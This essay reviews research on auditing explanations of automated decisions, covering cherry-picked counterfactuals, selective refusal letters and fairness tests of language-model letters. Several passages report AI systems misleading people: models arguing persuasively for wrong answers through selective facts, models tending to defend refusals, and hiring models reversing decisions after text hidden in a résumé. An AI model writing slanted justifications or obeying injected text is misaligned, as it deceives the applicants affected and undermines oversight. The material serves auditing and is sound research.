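A lender can also interfere with the explanation method. LIME and SHAP probe a classifier with artificial applications, many of them unlike any real one. Bordt and colleagues point out that a lender can change how the classifier treats these artificial applications without changing its decisions about real people. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, concludes that after-the-fact methods cannot certify that a system reasons fairly.

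### A checkable justification for almost everyone

Most refused people see only their own letter, whereas a published model describes the whole system. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, tested whether a discriminatory decision-maker could defend its decisions one letter at a time, even if recipients could check what it told them. They used the records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, which include whether each person reoffended within two years. The county assessed these people with COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts reoffending.

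Each justification consisted of up to two facts about a person's charge or criminal record and the claim that people who shared those facts had reoffended significantly more or less often than the whole group. Anyone with the public records could confirm this claim. The justifications never included age, sex or race, because a letter that cited them would look unethical or illegal.

To find these justifications, the simulated decision-maker tried every combination of facts on 4,937 past cases and kept those that passed a significance test. The recipient sees and checks only one justification, without knowing how many others the decision-maker tried. Some combinations will pass by luck. Even without luck, the decision-maker would have justifications to choose from, because everyone belongs to some groups that reoffend more than average and others that reoffend less. The decision-maker could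 truthfully tell someone with a minor charge and several earlier convictions either that people with such charges seldom reoffend or that people with such records often do.

Zhou and Joachims then tried to defend four systems' decisions about the remaining 1,235 people. One of the systems labelled people high-risk or low-risk by ranking them according to race.

| System | People with a usable justification (%) | Decisions that fit the justifications (%) |
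|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 91.5 | 66.7 |
| Ranking by race | 88.2 | 61.2 |
| Perfect prediction | 91.7 | 66.5 |
| Random decisions | 83.2 | 49.3 |

The racist system could give 88 per cent of people a justification that would pass a check. For 846 of the 1,235 people (68.5 per cent), the decision-maker could have justified either decision. These people could not tell from a sound justification whether the system had treated them fairly.

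This was a simulation, and no defendants judged the justifications. The justifications also explain why a decision might be reasonable, not what produced it. They would therefore fail the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied", but the recipient could not tell that from the letter.

The last column of the table shows how consistent the letters would look to people who compared them. For each justification, Zhou and Joachims calculated what share of the people it could describe had received the decision it supported. The average was 61 per cent for the racist system, so its justifications often fitted people who had received the opposite decision. But the average was only 66.5 per cent for a system that predicted perfectly. Any explanation short enough to read will have many exceptions, so an auditor can't treat contradictions as proof of bad faith.

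A different test worked much better. Zhou and Joachims wrote their own justifications, as an auditor might, and allowed these to mention race. With up to three facts per justification, the racist system's figure rose from 62 to 92 per cent, while the others rose by less than 2 points. They remain cautious because the figures rose for every system. Their racist system also used only race, and a system that gave race a small weight would presumably show a much smaller rise. Still, the test requires only the decisions and people's details, so an auditor could run it without reading the official explanations.

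### Choosing among true counterfactuals

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which Alice asks why a lender refused her a loan. Bob, who runs the model, tells her that it would have accepted her with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan. But the model would also have accepted her first application if she had been a man, with no other change. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, but he broke this rule to hide the role of gender.

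Alice's letter would pass any test of whether its advice works. It would arguably even count as a sufficient explanation, since the CJEU has suggested that a counterfactual can be one. But because of the letter, she lost the chance to show that the lender had discriminated against her.

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking by comparing the explanation with its alternatives:

e is cherry-picked if u(x, e′) > u(x, e) for some e′ in E(x)

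Here x is the application, E(x) is the set of explanations that the procedure could have produced for it, and u is the provider's rule for scoring them. (A fixed rule has to settle ties.) The definition works only if the provider chose u before seeing the candidates. In another of their examples, a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan, and two of the possible counterfactuals are:

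| | Her application | Counterfactual A | Counterfactual B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €25,000 | €28,000 | €26,000 |
| Gender | Female | Male | Female |
| Job | Temporary | Temporary | Permanent |
| Age | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| Number of changes | | 2 | 3 |
| Distance from her application | | 1.044 | 1.025 |

A is better if the rule is to change as few facts as possible, and B is better if the rule is to minimise distance on a standard scale. Because both rules are reasonable, a lender that wants to hide the role of gender can look at the candidate explanations, send B, and then say that it always minimises distance. Hinns and colleagues call this *omittance*.

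They also used census data on income to test how often an auditor would notice. The simulated provider avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, marital status or family relationship, but claimed to prefer the fewest changes. The auditor had the full code and could generate the alternatives. Nothing looked wrong in the first 10 cases, but by the 100th the auditor would have found 8 in which the provider had passed over a better explanation. At that rate, an auditor needs to check about 36 randomly chosen cases to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

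Detection is harder if the provider doesn't disclose the *random seeds*, the numbers that determine how the random steps turn out. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run could change any fact and the other could change only the non-sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so its explanations looked better by the usual measure of quality. An auditor relying on that measure would have had no reason to suspect that run.

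People who compare their letters can occasionally catch a lie about the type of model. Suppose a lender says it uses a linear scorecard, in which each fact always counts in the same direction. If the lender tells one applicant that a higher income would have led to approval, and tells another that a lower income would have, the two explanations cannot both be true of such a scorecard.

Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the provider's choices in advance instead of trying to detect abuse afterwards. A regulator could set the scoring rule, the method and the random seeds for a whole sector, such as banking. Without such limits, even an auditor who reproduces a letter learns that the stated procedure can produce it, but not whether the provider tried other procedures and discarded the results.

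### How many appeals a letter can prevent

Selective letters can work even on people who know that the sender is being selective. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with an example in which a prosecutor and a rational judge both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the result honestly. If the prosecutor chooses the investigation that leads to the most convictions, the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants, despite knowing what the prosecutor is doing.

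The same reasoning applies to refusal letters, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. A decision-maker refuses 1,000 people, 300 of them wrongly. People appeal if they think the chance of a mistake is above 20 per cent. The decision-maker sends a reassuring letter to all 700 people it rightly refused and to 58 per cent of those it wrongly refused, which is 174 people. For someone who receives the letter, the chance of a mistake is

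174 / (700 + 174) = 19.9 per cent

so nobody who receives it appeals. The other 126 people get a different letter, realise that their refusals were wrong, and appeal.

| Letters | Appeals | Wrongly refused people who appeal |
|---|---|---|
| The same letter to everyone | 1,000 | 300 |
| A letter that tells each person whether the refusal was wrong | 300 | 300 |
| The selective letters | 126 | 126 |

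The reassuring letter can be entirely true. It could contain any statement, such as a remark about the person's savings, that is true of all the rightly refused people and of 58 per cent of the others.

Suppose that an appeal costs an applicant 20 and winning one is worth 100, so people appeal only if their chance of winning is above 20 per cent. If everyone gets the same letter, all 1,000 applicants appeal and 300 win, for a total gain of 300 × 100 − 1,000 × 20 = 10,000. With the selective letters, only 126 appeal and all of them win, for a total gain of 126 × 80 = 10,080. Honest letters would have given applicants 24,000. Applicants therefore gain almost nothing from the selective letters compared with identical ones, while the decision-maker has 874 fewer appeals to handle.

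*Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) applies the same theory to advice on improving an application, and proves that the decision-maker's best policy leaves neither side worse off on average and can benefit the decision-maker significantly. But applicants in the example of the letters are also no worse off than with no information, yet they lose more than half of what honesty would have given them.

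The illustration assumes the decision-maker knows which refusals are wrong, but a rough idea is enough. Suppose 500 of the refusals are close calls, half of them wrong, and 500 are clear cases, a tenth of them wrong. If the decision-maker told people which kind of refusal they had received, the 500 people with close calls would appeal. It can instead send the reassuring letter to everyone with a clear case and to 166 of the people with close calls. The chance of a mistake among recipients is then (50 + 83)/666, or just under 20 per cent, and appeals fall to 334.

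Applicants in the illustration also know how the decision-maker chooses its letters, which real applicants don't. A real decision-maker could therefore send the reassuring letter to everyone and might prevent even more appeals.

### What language models add

A decision-maker without a language model has to pick its reasons from standard paragraphs or from the output of an algorithm. A language model can write a separate argument for each applicant, using whatever in the file supports the refusal, and can produce twenty versions as easily as one. An organisation could test versions on real applicants and keep the one that led to the fewest appeals. It would then send discouraging letters even if nobody there intended them to discourage.

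In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) tested how well models argue for an answer that somebody else has chosen. They took 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and assigned the second-best answer to each. One question was what the government sometimes has too much of. GPT-3.5 argued that the assigned answer, "trouble", was "definitely" correct, though it was wrong according to the answer key.

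People rated how convincing the wrong answers were, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanations. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. The answers were about the same for all three models, so the ratings before any explanation should have been too, but they differed by up to 0.78 points. That is more than any model's explanations added, so the study can't reliably rank the models. It also had no comparison group that rated the answers twice without reading anything in between.

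The readers gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, although every explanation defended a wrong answer. Ajwani and colleagues conclude that such explanations usually mislead by choosing which true facts to present. They used a second model to label persuasion techniques. It labelled 67 to 79 per cent of the explanations as using selective evidence, and 79 to 90 per cent as making the chosen answer look good by comparison with the others.

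These techniques would be a poor basis for a detector. The study didn't count them in explanations of correct answers, and Ajwani and colleagues expect they would appear there too. An honest letter about a correct refusal also leaves out most of the file and says why the applicant fell short of others.

They advise developers not to use language models to explain wrong answers. A decision-maker can hardly follow this advice, since it usually doesn't know which of its refusals are wrong. They also suggest giving the explainer as many of the decision system's internal signals as possible. This is more practical, because a model that receives signals showing a case was close can at least include that in its explanation.

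### Where the slant comes from

A slanted letter may result from what the decision-maker asked for, how the developer trained the model, or the model's tendency to defend whatever outcome it is given. Each cause has a different remedy and a different person to hold responsible.

In the experiment by Ajwani and colleagues, the prompts told the models to "convince the audience" that the wrong answer was definitely correct and, for the everyday questions, not to acknowledge that the other options were possible. The results mainly show that models from 2022 and 2023 followed such instructions competently. We can't tell from them what the models would have written if asked simply to explain the answer.

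Omissions also occur without any such request. Arunkumar V asked models only to explain why a request was denied, and many small models left out reasons that would have led to a second refusal. An incomplete letter is therefore weak evidence that anyone wanted to discourage an appeal. But even this neutral wording presents the refusal as settled and includes no instruction to mention evidence against it.

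Developers commonly train models on people's judgments of which answer is better. If those people prefer confident, one-sided text, training will reward it. This worry is reasonable because participants who judged answers to science problems for Palod and colleagues gave their highest ratings to explanations that argued for one side. But Ajwani and colleagues tested only finished models, so they can't separate this effect from the others. A researcher could compare versions of a model from before and after this training, using the same refusals and instructions. An outsider can do this only if the developer has released both versions.

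The best evidence that models tend to defend an outcome comes from Van den Bulck and colleagues, who found that the models' errors mostly made a refusal look more sensible. Training could have produced this tendency, and the study didn't test whether the models would defend a refusal that the file showed to be wrong.

No published experiment appears to have tested how a language model defends a bad decision to the person it affects. Arunkumar V comes closest, since some of the models addressed their explanations to the person who had made the request. But the refusals were correct under the rules, and nobody who was refused read the explanations.

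Part of the experiment would be inexpensive because it needs no applicants. A researcher could give a model the file of the borrower whose car loan the lender still counted, along with a receipt showing she had repaid it. Some prompts would ask for a plain explanation and others for a letter that keeps appeals low. If the model mentioned the receipt less often under the second prompt, the difference would measure the effect of the instructions. If it usually left out the receipt even under the plain prompt, but reliably mentioned equally relevant facts that supported the refusal, that would be evidence that it tends to defend the outcome.

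Any such results would need a comparison with letters that people write. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that an agency could manipulate its system to produce justifications "designed to discourage appeals", but adds that human-written explanations have the same problem. Courts can require officials to give their true reasons, but can't easily see what those were. An agency that uses a language model can at least save the model's instructions and drafts.

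### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can run more checks the more access they have, but each check leaves something hidden.

| What the outsider has | What they can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One letter and the person's own application | Whether the stated facts are correct | Other true facts that would have supported an appeal |
| Letters from many people | Whether they contradict each other or the type of model the decision-maker says it uses | Whether a contradiction comes from bad faith or from simplification |
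| Many people's details and decisions | Whether race or sex accounts for the decisions better than the stated reasons do | The reason for any one refusal |
| Permission to query the system | Whether a counterfactual works, and whether changing only the person's sex would also work | Factors that nobody thinks to test |
| The code, seeds and scoring rule | Whether the stated procedure produces this explanation | Runs and rules that the decision-maker tried and dropped |
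| The language model, its instructions and the saved drafts | Whether anyone asked for a discouraging letter, and how neutral instructions change it | Slant that appears under any instructions |

Applicants who organise themselves usually get no further than the second or third row. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) proves that an audit needs more data when each explanation covers a smaller range of cases. That range is typically tiny when a system uses many facts about each person. The paper concludes that people who have only their decisions and explanations can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy, and that a third party with more access must do the audit.

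Researchers disagree about whether that third party should use the explanations. Bordt and colleagues think that an auditor who can query the system should ignore them and test the decisions directly, because the provider has no incentive to choose explanations that reveal discrimination. But *XAudit* (2022) finds counterfactuals extremely helpful to an auditor who is querying a confidential model. With a linear model, for example, the nearest counterfactual changes each fact in proportion to its weight, so a single answer can reveal a great deal about the weights.

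Both positions are reasonable, but the second depends on honest answers. An auditor can confirm with one query that a counterfactual reverses the decision, but needs many more to confirm that the provider hasn't passed over a nearer one, such as one involving gender. When interests conflict, auditors should treat the provider's counterfactuals as hints and choose their own tests.

None of these checks measures whether the letters stop people with good cases from appealing. A regulator or ombudsman could measure this by re-deciding a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. In the illustration with 1,000 refusals, the selective letters leave 874 without an appeal, and about 20% of those are wrong. With honest letters, none of the unappealed refusals would be wrong. The success rate of appeals would not reveal the difference, because everyone who appeals has a good case with either kind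 of letter.

People also let wrong refusals stand because appealing is slow or expensive, so a high error rate in the sample wouldn't prove that the letters had discouraged them. The regulator could have the decision-maker assign two versions of the letter at random and compare the error rates among the refusals that nobody appealed. The regulator would need the case files and someone competent to decide the cases again, but not access to the model that wrote the letters.

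## Comparing explanations across many people and groups

A woman whose lender explains a refusal in three vague lines can't tell whether a man with the same finances would have got three detailed paragraphs. An auditor can check by changing the name on her file to a man's and having the model write the letter again. The decision stays the same, so this tests whether the model explains the same refusal differently to different people, not what caused the refusal. One pair of letters proves little, because a model's wording varies for many reasons. The auditor needs many pairs and an estimate of how much the letters would have differed without the name change.

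### Eighty scenarios and five models

For *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each had two versions that differed only in the person's sex, race, age, religion or a combination of these. The prompt stated the decision and asked for an explanation. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, explained the decision in both versions, which gave 400 pairs of explanations to compare on eight measures.

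| Measure | How it works |
|---|---|
| Length | Number of words |
| Distinct reasons | Number of clusters of sentences with similar meanings |
| Tone | A score from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) |
| Hedging | Points for phrases such as "unclear" (3), "might" (2) and "generally" (1), divided by the number of words |
| Reading level | US school grade needed to follow the text |
| Vocabulary | Different words as a share of all words |
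| Specialist terms | Share of words on a list for the field |
| Link to the decision | How much the text changes when the model has to justify the opposite decision |

None of these measures shows whether an explanation is true. Veldanda left out factual correctness because it would have needed expert labels.

For each pair, Veldanda took the absolute difference between the two explanations, ignoring which group scored higher, and tested whether the typical difference was above zero. It was for all eight measures, with corrected p-values below 10⁻⁶². Veldanda concludes that the disparities in style are systematic and robust.

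The test can't support that conclusion. An absolute difference is never negative, and it is zero only when two texts score exactly the same. Two letters about the same person would usually pass too. The test (a Wilcoxon signed-rank test) ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If all *n* differences are positive, the sum is as large as it can be, and the test statistic depends only on *n*:

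z = [n(n + 1)/4] / √[n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24]

For 400 pairs, this gives 17.3 and a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁷, whether the explanations differ by one word or a hundred. Veldanda's smallest corrected p-value is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷, which means that the explanations almost always differed in some way.

The effect sizes have the same flaw. Veldanda divides the average absolute difference by its standard deviation, gets values from 0.46 to 0.86, and calls them small to large. But if the differences were just noise, following a bell curve centred on zero, the ratio would be √(2/π) / √(1 − 2/π), or about 1.32, which is larger than any of the effects in the main results.

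The study has no same-group baseline, such as a comparison of explanations for two white men with different names. Qwen3 32B's explanations differed in length by 74 words on average and LLaMA 3.3 70B's by 12.6, but without a baseline nobody can tell whether Qwen3 is more biased or just more erratic. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other, and it might do the same with two people from the same group.

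Veldanda also reports signed differences, which show which group got more. Of 25 combinations of measure and attribute, four showed significant differences. Women's explanations were 17.3 words longer than men's and gave 1.25 more reasons. Muslims' explanations gave 1.55 fewer reasons than Christians' and were about half a school grade harder to read. No difference by race was significant.

Even these four results are shaky. The p-value for Muslims getting fewer reasons is 0.032, apparently before any correction for the number of tests. These studies usually correct with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and counts the *k*-th as significant if it is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, or if a larger p-value meets the limit for its own rank. With 25 tests, a p-value of 0.032 would pass only if at least 16 results were about as strong, but just four were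 below 0.05. The religion results also come from only eight scenarios, each used with five models, so one odd scenario could count five times.

### Measuring the noise with a placebo

The same problem also affects medical audits of decisions. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, gave a clinical model the same patient ten times and found that its action differed in 8.7 per cent of pairs of runs, a rate they call the *instability floor*. This floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent for five other models.

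They also worked out how little a real bias adds to the number of changed decisions:

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + δ²

Here δ is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of getting a given decision. Suppose a model approves an application 80 per cent of the time under a man's name and 70 per cent under a woman's. The floors are 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent and 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent, which average 37 per cent. The woman's disadvantage of 10 percentage points raises the flip rate only to 38 per cent. An auditor who counted changed decisions would probably miss this disadvantage, but one who counted how many changes went against women could find it with enough cases.

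Running the same prompt twice doesn't show how much a model's answers vary when the prompt is edited, and any edit can change them. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of them. When they instead reworded a sentence without changing its meaning, it changed 14.1 per cent. They then reanalysed an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests were significant when compared with a rewording baseline of this kind. The method still detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

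A good placebo resembles the real edit as closely as possible. Rastogi used an irrelevant sentence of similar length. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted the word "standing" where other prompts had "Black" or "White". Across five models, "standing" changed the accuracy score by −0.008 and "Black" changed it by +0.102, so the act of inserting a word explains little of the change from "Black". For names, the natural placebo is another name from the same group. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, includes a swap from "Keisha" to "Aaliyah", both Black women's names.

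With two names from each group, an auditor can repair the absolute differences in Veldanda's study:

excess = average difference between groups − average difference within groups

Suppose the model uses one file to write letters of 150 and 170 words under two men's names, and 140 and 160 words under two women's names. The four differences in length between a man's letter and a woman's average 15 words, and the two differences between letters for the same sex average 20. Subtracting the second average from the first gives an excess of −5, so in this file the letters varied no more between the sexes than within them. Over many files, the excess averages zero if sex makes no difference to a letter's length.

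### Justifying the opposite decision

Veldanda's eighth measure uses a clever device. After the model has explained a refusal, a new prompt says that the lender approved the same application and asks the model to explain that. Software converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

EFP = 1 − cos(explanation, explanation of the opposite decision)

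A low score suggests boilerplate, such as "We carefully reviewed your income, debts and credit history." That sentence could introduce an approval or a denial, and it gives the applicant nothing to dispute. If the letters to one group score lower than those to another, the first group may be getting more boilerplate.

A high score doesn't mean the explanation is true, since a model that argues well for any decision it is given will also score high. *What Would Falsify It?* distinguishes explaining an answer the model chose from justifying one imposed on it. In Veldanda's study, the prompts imposed both decisions. The method therefore suits a lender that decides by rules and uses a model only to write the letter, but it can't test whether a model correctly explains its own decision.

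This measure needs a baseline too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), models acting as judges substantially rewrote their explanations even when their verdict stayed the same. An auditor should ask for two explanations of the refusal and one of the approval. If the two refusal explanations differ by 0.10, and a refusal explanation differs from the approval explanation by 0.14, the decision accounts for only about 0.04 of the 0.14.

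Veldanda tried two instructions on the two models with the largest disparities, one to ignore personal characteristics and the other to explain equally well to everyone. Both reduced group differences on the opposite-decision measure by 78 to 95 per cent, though Veldanda warns that the explanations may simply have become equally generic. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or reading level. Veldanda suggests that models acquire these inequalities in training, but ordinary variation in wording would also persist under such instructions.

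### Where a group difference comes from

Van den Bulck and colleagues, who studied letters about classifier decisions, capture the direction of differences better because they compare signed scores. They also try to find the cause of each difference. They had the five models write about each person under three conditions: the prompt disclosed the person's protected attributes (such as sex, race or health), withheld them, or changed the value of one. They made five comparisons from the results.

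| Comparison | Whose letters | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| D1, total | Two groups, attributes disclosed | Any cause |
| D2, indirect | Two groups, attributes withheld | Other facts in their files |
| D3, disclosure | The same people, disclosed and withheld | Telling the model the attribute |
| D4, direct | The same people, true and swapped | The value of the attribute |
| D5, value | People from different groups, shown with the same attributes | Other facts in their files, even when the label is the same |

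They found 59 significant differences, 19 in accuracy, 34 in which facts the letters mentioned and 6 in tone.

The differences in accuracy between groups came mostly from facts in the files. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years' experience counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o-mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. That much experience was more common among women (53 per cent) than men (26 per cent), so the model correctly stated whether the most important fact helped or hurt the person in only 37 per cent of women's letters, compared with 70 per cent of men's. The same error affected younger employees, and relabelling them as older barely changed it. Hiding protected attributes therefore wouldn't help, and it sometimes made the letters less accurate. When the prompt withheld them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in stating women's details fell from 95.6 to 84.2 per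 cent.

Differences in what the letters mentioned came mainly from the protected attributes themselves, although the models rarely named them. The average letter mentioned between 1.1 and 6.8 per cent of the protected attributes in the dataset, depending on the model. Outside the student data, 45 of 46 mentions were disclaimers that the attributes had played no part.

These disclaimers took up space in letters limited to 250 words. In the law-school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer for 38 per cent of non-white applicants and 12 per cent of white ones. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, their figure fell to 10 per cent. Non-white applicants' letters mentioned 28.0 per cent of the secondary facts (those outside the three most important) when the prompt withheld race and 14.7 per cent when it disclosed race.

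This drop is smaller than it sounds because there were only three secondary facts. Across 50 letters, mentions fell from 42 to 22, or from 0.84 to 0.44 per letter, and every letter still covered the three main facts. The evidence that non-white applicants got less explanation than white applicants is also weaker than the headline suggests. The paper's averages imply that white applicants' letters mentioned 26.0 per cent of the secondary facts, but the gap between the groups isn't among the significant results. Relabelling non-white applicants as white also didn't significantly change how many secondary facts their letters mentioned. With race withheld, Ministral 14B mentioned one fact, admission test scores, more often for non-white applicants (66.7 per cent) than for white ones (11.1 per cent), for no clear reason.

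GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 27.9 per cent of letters to students in poor health and in 1.8 per cent of letters to those in good health. Nearly half of these mentions falsely presented health as a factor in the outcome, although the prompt specified that the classifier hadn't used it.

Differences in tone were small. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), GPT-4.1's letters to boys scored 0.37 and its letters to girls 0.44. The gap is equivalent to changing about one in 30 emotionally loaded words from positive to negative. Relabelling girls as boys lowered their letters' score to 0.36, so the label seems to matter, but the difference is too small to notice in a single letter. Word lists are also a crude way to measure tone. Letters about credit looked the most negative partly because "risk" counts as a negative word.

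The researchers corrected for multiple tests within small batches, one for each combination of dataset, model, attribute and type of measure. D1 has about 100 usable batches. Nine contained a finding, and chance alone could produce a false finding in up to five. The disclaimers are among the more convincing results because swapping the label also changed them. The prompt told the model that the classifier hadn't used protected attributes, which may have encouraged disclaimers. A lender could put one standard sentence in every letter, outside the word limit.

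The two most expensive models showed no significant differences between groups when the prompt omitted protected attributes. With 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed small differences.

### When the format produces the verdict

How an auditor asks for a judgment can also create or hide a difference. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and looked at decisions without explanations. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction.

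Their placebo groups are more useful to an auditor of letters than the null result. When the models ranked four copies of one application with names signalling different races, they declared a tie every time. They also declared a tie every time in the placebo groups, where the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. This format therefore could not have revealed a preference about anything, and the ties between races are not proof of fairness. When the researchers mixed applications of different quality, the ties disappeared.

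Placebo tests, which involved no comparison between demographic groups, also changed the conclusion about whether models recognise a disguised fairness test. When given a list of possible purposes, the models identified 70 per cent of the disguised tests as tests of fairness, but they said the same of 74 per cent of the placebos. The list had been suggesting the answer. When the models described the purpose in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias for only 2 per cent of the disguised tests and 5 per cent of the placebos.

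The researchers' own schedule nearly misled them because it had paired Black names with weaker applications. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants' ratings seemed to drop 0.32 standard deviations below white applicants'. On the same applications, the effect of the rewording was −0.01. An audit of letters could go wrong in the same way if one group's files were more complicated and needed longer explanations.

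The paper's title claims more than its data support. Being listed first had an effect of 0.094 standard deviations and the largest demographic effect was 0.049, but the difference could easily be chance. The null result also doesn't rule out small disparities. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their method by planting artificial disparities in the triage rankings. It measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero.

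### Checking stated reasons against résumés

Letters to two groups can be equally long and polite while one group's letters contain more false statements. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) could check for false statements in *Can AI Judge You?* because they had built the 210 résumés themselves and knew which qualifications each contained. When they removed required qualifications, the four models they tested detected between 26 and 87 per cent of the removals. A model that misses a removal credits the candidate with a qualification the résumé no longer shows.

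They also compared 2,191 assessments before and after a request for a different decision, which came either from someone without authority or from text hidden in the résumé. In all 93 cases where the decision reversed, the justification had a new problem, such as crediting the candidate with a missing qualification or contradicting the decision. This was to be expected if the original decision was right, because the résumé and hiring rule hadn't changed and no honest justification for the opposite decision existed. Among the 2,098 unchanged decisions, 8 justifications (0.4 per cent) had new problems. This rate excludes mistakes that were already there, so it is weak evidence of how accurate ordinary explanations are.

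The same study shows why a striking pair of cases proves little about discrimination. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference between Indian surnames associated with protected castes and other surnames. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave very different scores to "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is associated with a protected caste, and "Pooja Duraisamy". Both scored 85 with the same full résumé, but when it was weakened, Nadar scored 55 and Duraisamy 78. In another case, the candidate with the surname associated with a protected caste scored 78 and the other 55. Someone who compared her letter with a friend's might find a gap like this and reasonably suspect discrimination, but a search through 80 names will turn up gaps in both directions.

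The researchers used names associated with racial and ethnic groups to compare ten combinations of group and gender, or 45 pairs for each condition. After correction, 29 comparisons were significant for Nemotron-3-Ultra and none for the other three models. A hiring audit therefore has to test the model the employer uses.

### A counterfactual for each candidate

A group average doesn't identify the people whose decisions need review. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes scoring every candidate twice:

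Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′)

Here s(x) is the candidate's real score, and x′ is the same candidate with sex, race and age set to the values of the advantaged group. If s(x) falls below the threshold and s(x′) passes, the protected attributes changed the decision. In one example, a candidate scored 28.1 and failed, but would have scored 66.3 and passed with those attributes changed. An auditor can compare this result with the candidate's letter. If education is the only reason given in the letter, the explanation omits the effect of the protected attributes.

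The method's own explanation is incomplete. It attributes −9.83 points to sex, −7.16 to age and −4.52 to race, a total of −21.5, but the score changed by 38.1 points. The figures come from a simpler linear model fitted to the scores, so a candidate who received them would see little more than half of the change explained.

Barach tested the method on classifiers trained on census and criminal-justice records, using high income as a stand-in for being hired. In the census data, changing the attributes altered 8.0 per cent of decisions, but only 0.9 per cent were rejections that would have become approvals. Most of the altered decisions had originally gone in the person's favour. Barach reports that the size of the shift identifies altered decisions with an AUROC of 0.963, against 0.672 for group membership. But the two scores used to measure the shift also define an altered decision, so an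 auditor who has both can identify every altered decision directly.

The method also misses bias that comes through facts counted as merit, such as education or working hours. After Barach corrected every flagged decision in the census data, women's rate of favourable decisions rose from 8 to 45 per cent of men's, still below the 80 per cent that American guidance uses as a warning threshold. If a language model does the scoring, the auditor also needs to repeat the runs and test a swap between names from the same group. Otherwise, a case like Pooja Nadar's could be mistaken for discrimination.

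### An audit plan for a lender's letters

Suppose a lender decides loan applications by fixed rules and uses a language model to write the refusal letters. An auditor wants to know whether a name that signals the applicant's sex or ethnicity changes how much the applicant learns from the letter. The main measure is the number of *usable facts* in the letter. A usable fact is a reason that applied to the refusal, given with the applicant's correct figure and the limit it failed to meet. A program can check these facts against the rules and the applicant's file. Length and tone are secondary measures, because a longer or warmer letter may be no more useful.

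The auditor draws 300 refused applications at random. For each application, the model writes eight letters with the decision and the facts unchanged. If the gap between groups varies across applications with a standard deviation of one fact, about 240 applications give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average gap of 0.2 facts at the 2.5 per cent significance level. The rest allow for letters that fail to generate. A pilot on 50 other applications can check the assumed standard deviation.

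| Letters per file | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Two with different names from the applicant's own group | Placebo: how much letters vary within a group |
| Two with names signalling the other sex | Effect of sex |
| Two with names signalling another ethnicity | Effect of ethnicity |
| Two with no name, sex or ethnicity | Effect of withholding the information |

The auditor uses the lender's real prompt and picks names at random from a long list for each group, so that one unusual name can't determine the result. On the pilot files, a secret instruction makes the model leave out one fact for one group. If the audit can't find this omission, the auditor fixes the audit before going further.

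The auditor writes down the decision rule before seeing any letters:

1. For each file, subtract the average number of usable facts under one group's names from the average under the other's, keeping the sign. Test sex and ethnicity separately. The smaller p-value must be below 0.025 and, if it passes, the larger must be below 0.05 (Holm's correction).
2. Report a gap only if it passes this test and averages at least 0.2 facts. Run the same test on the two placebo letters, in random order, which should show no gap.
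3. Report that there is no gap as large as 0.2 only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Call anything else inconclusive.
4. Correct all the secondary measures together with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and treat them as leads for another audit.

The auditor also has to check the letters the lender actually sent, because swapping names can't reveal errors that come from the facts in people's files. The auditor compares the rate of false statements in letters to women and to men, then looks for the facts that triggered those statements, as Van den Bulck and colleagues did with work experience.

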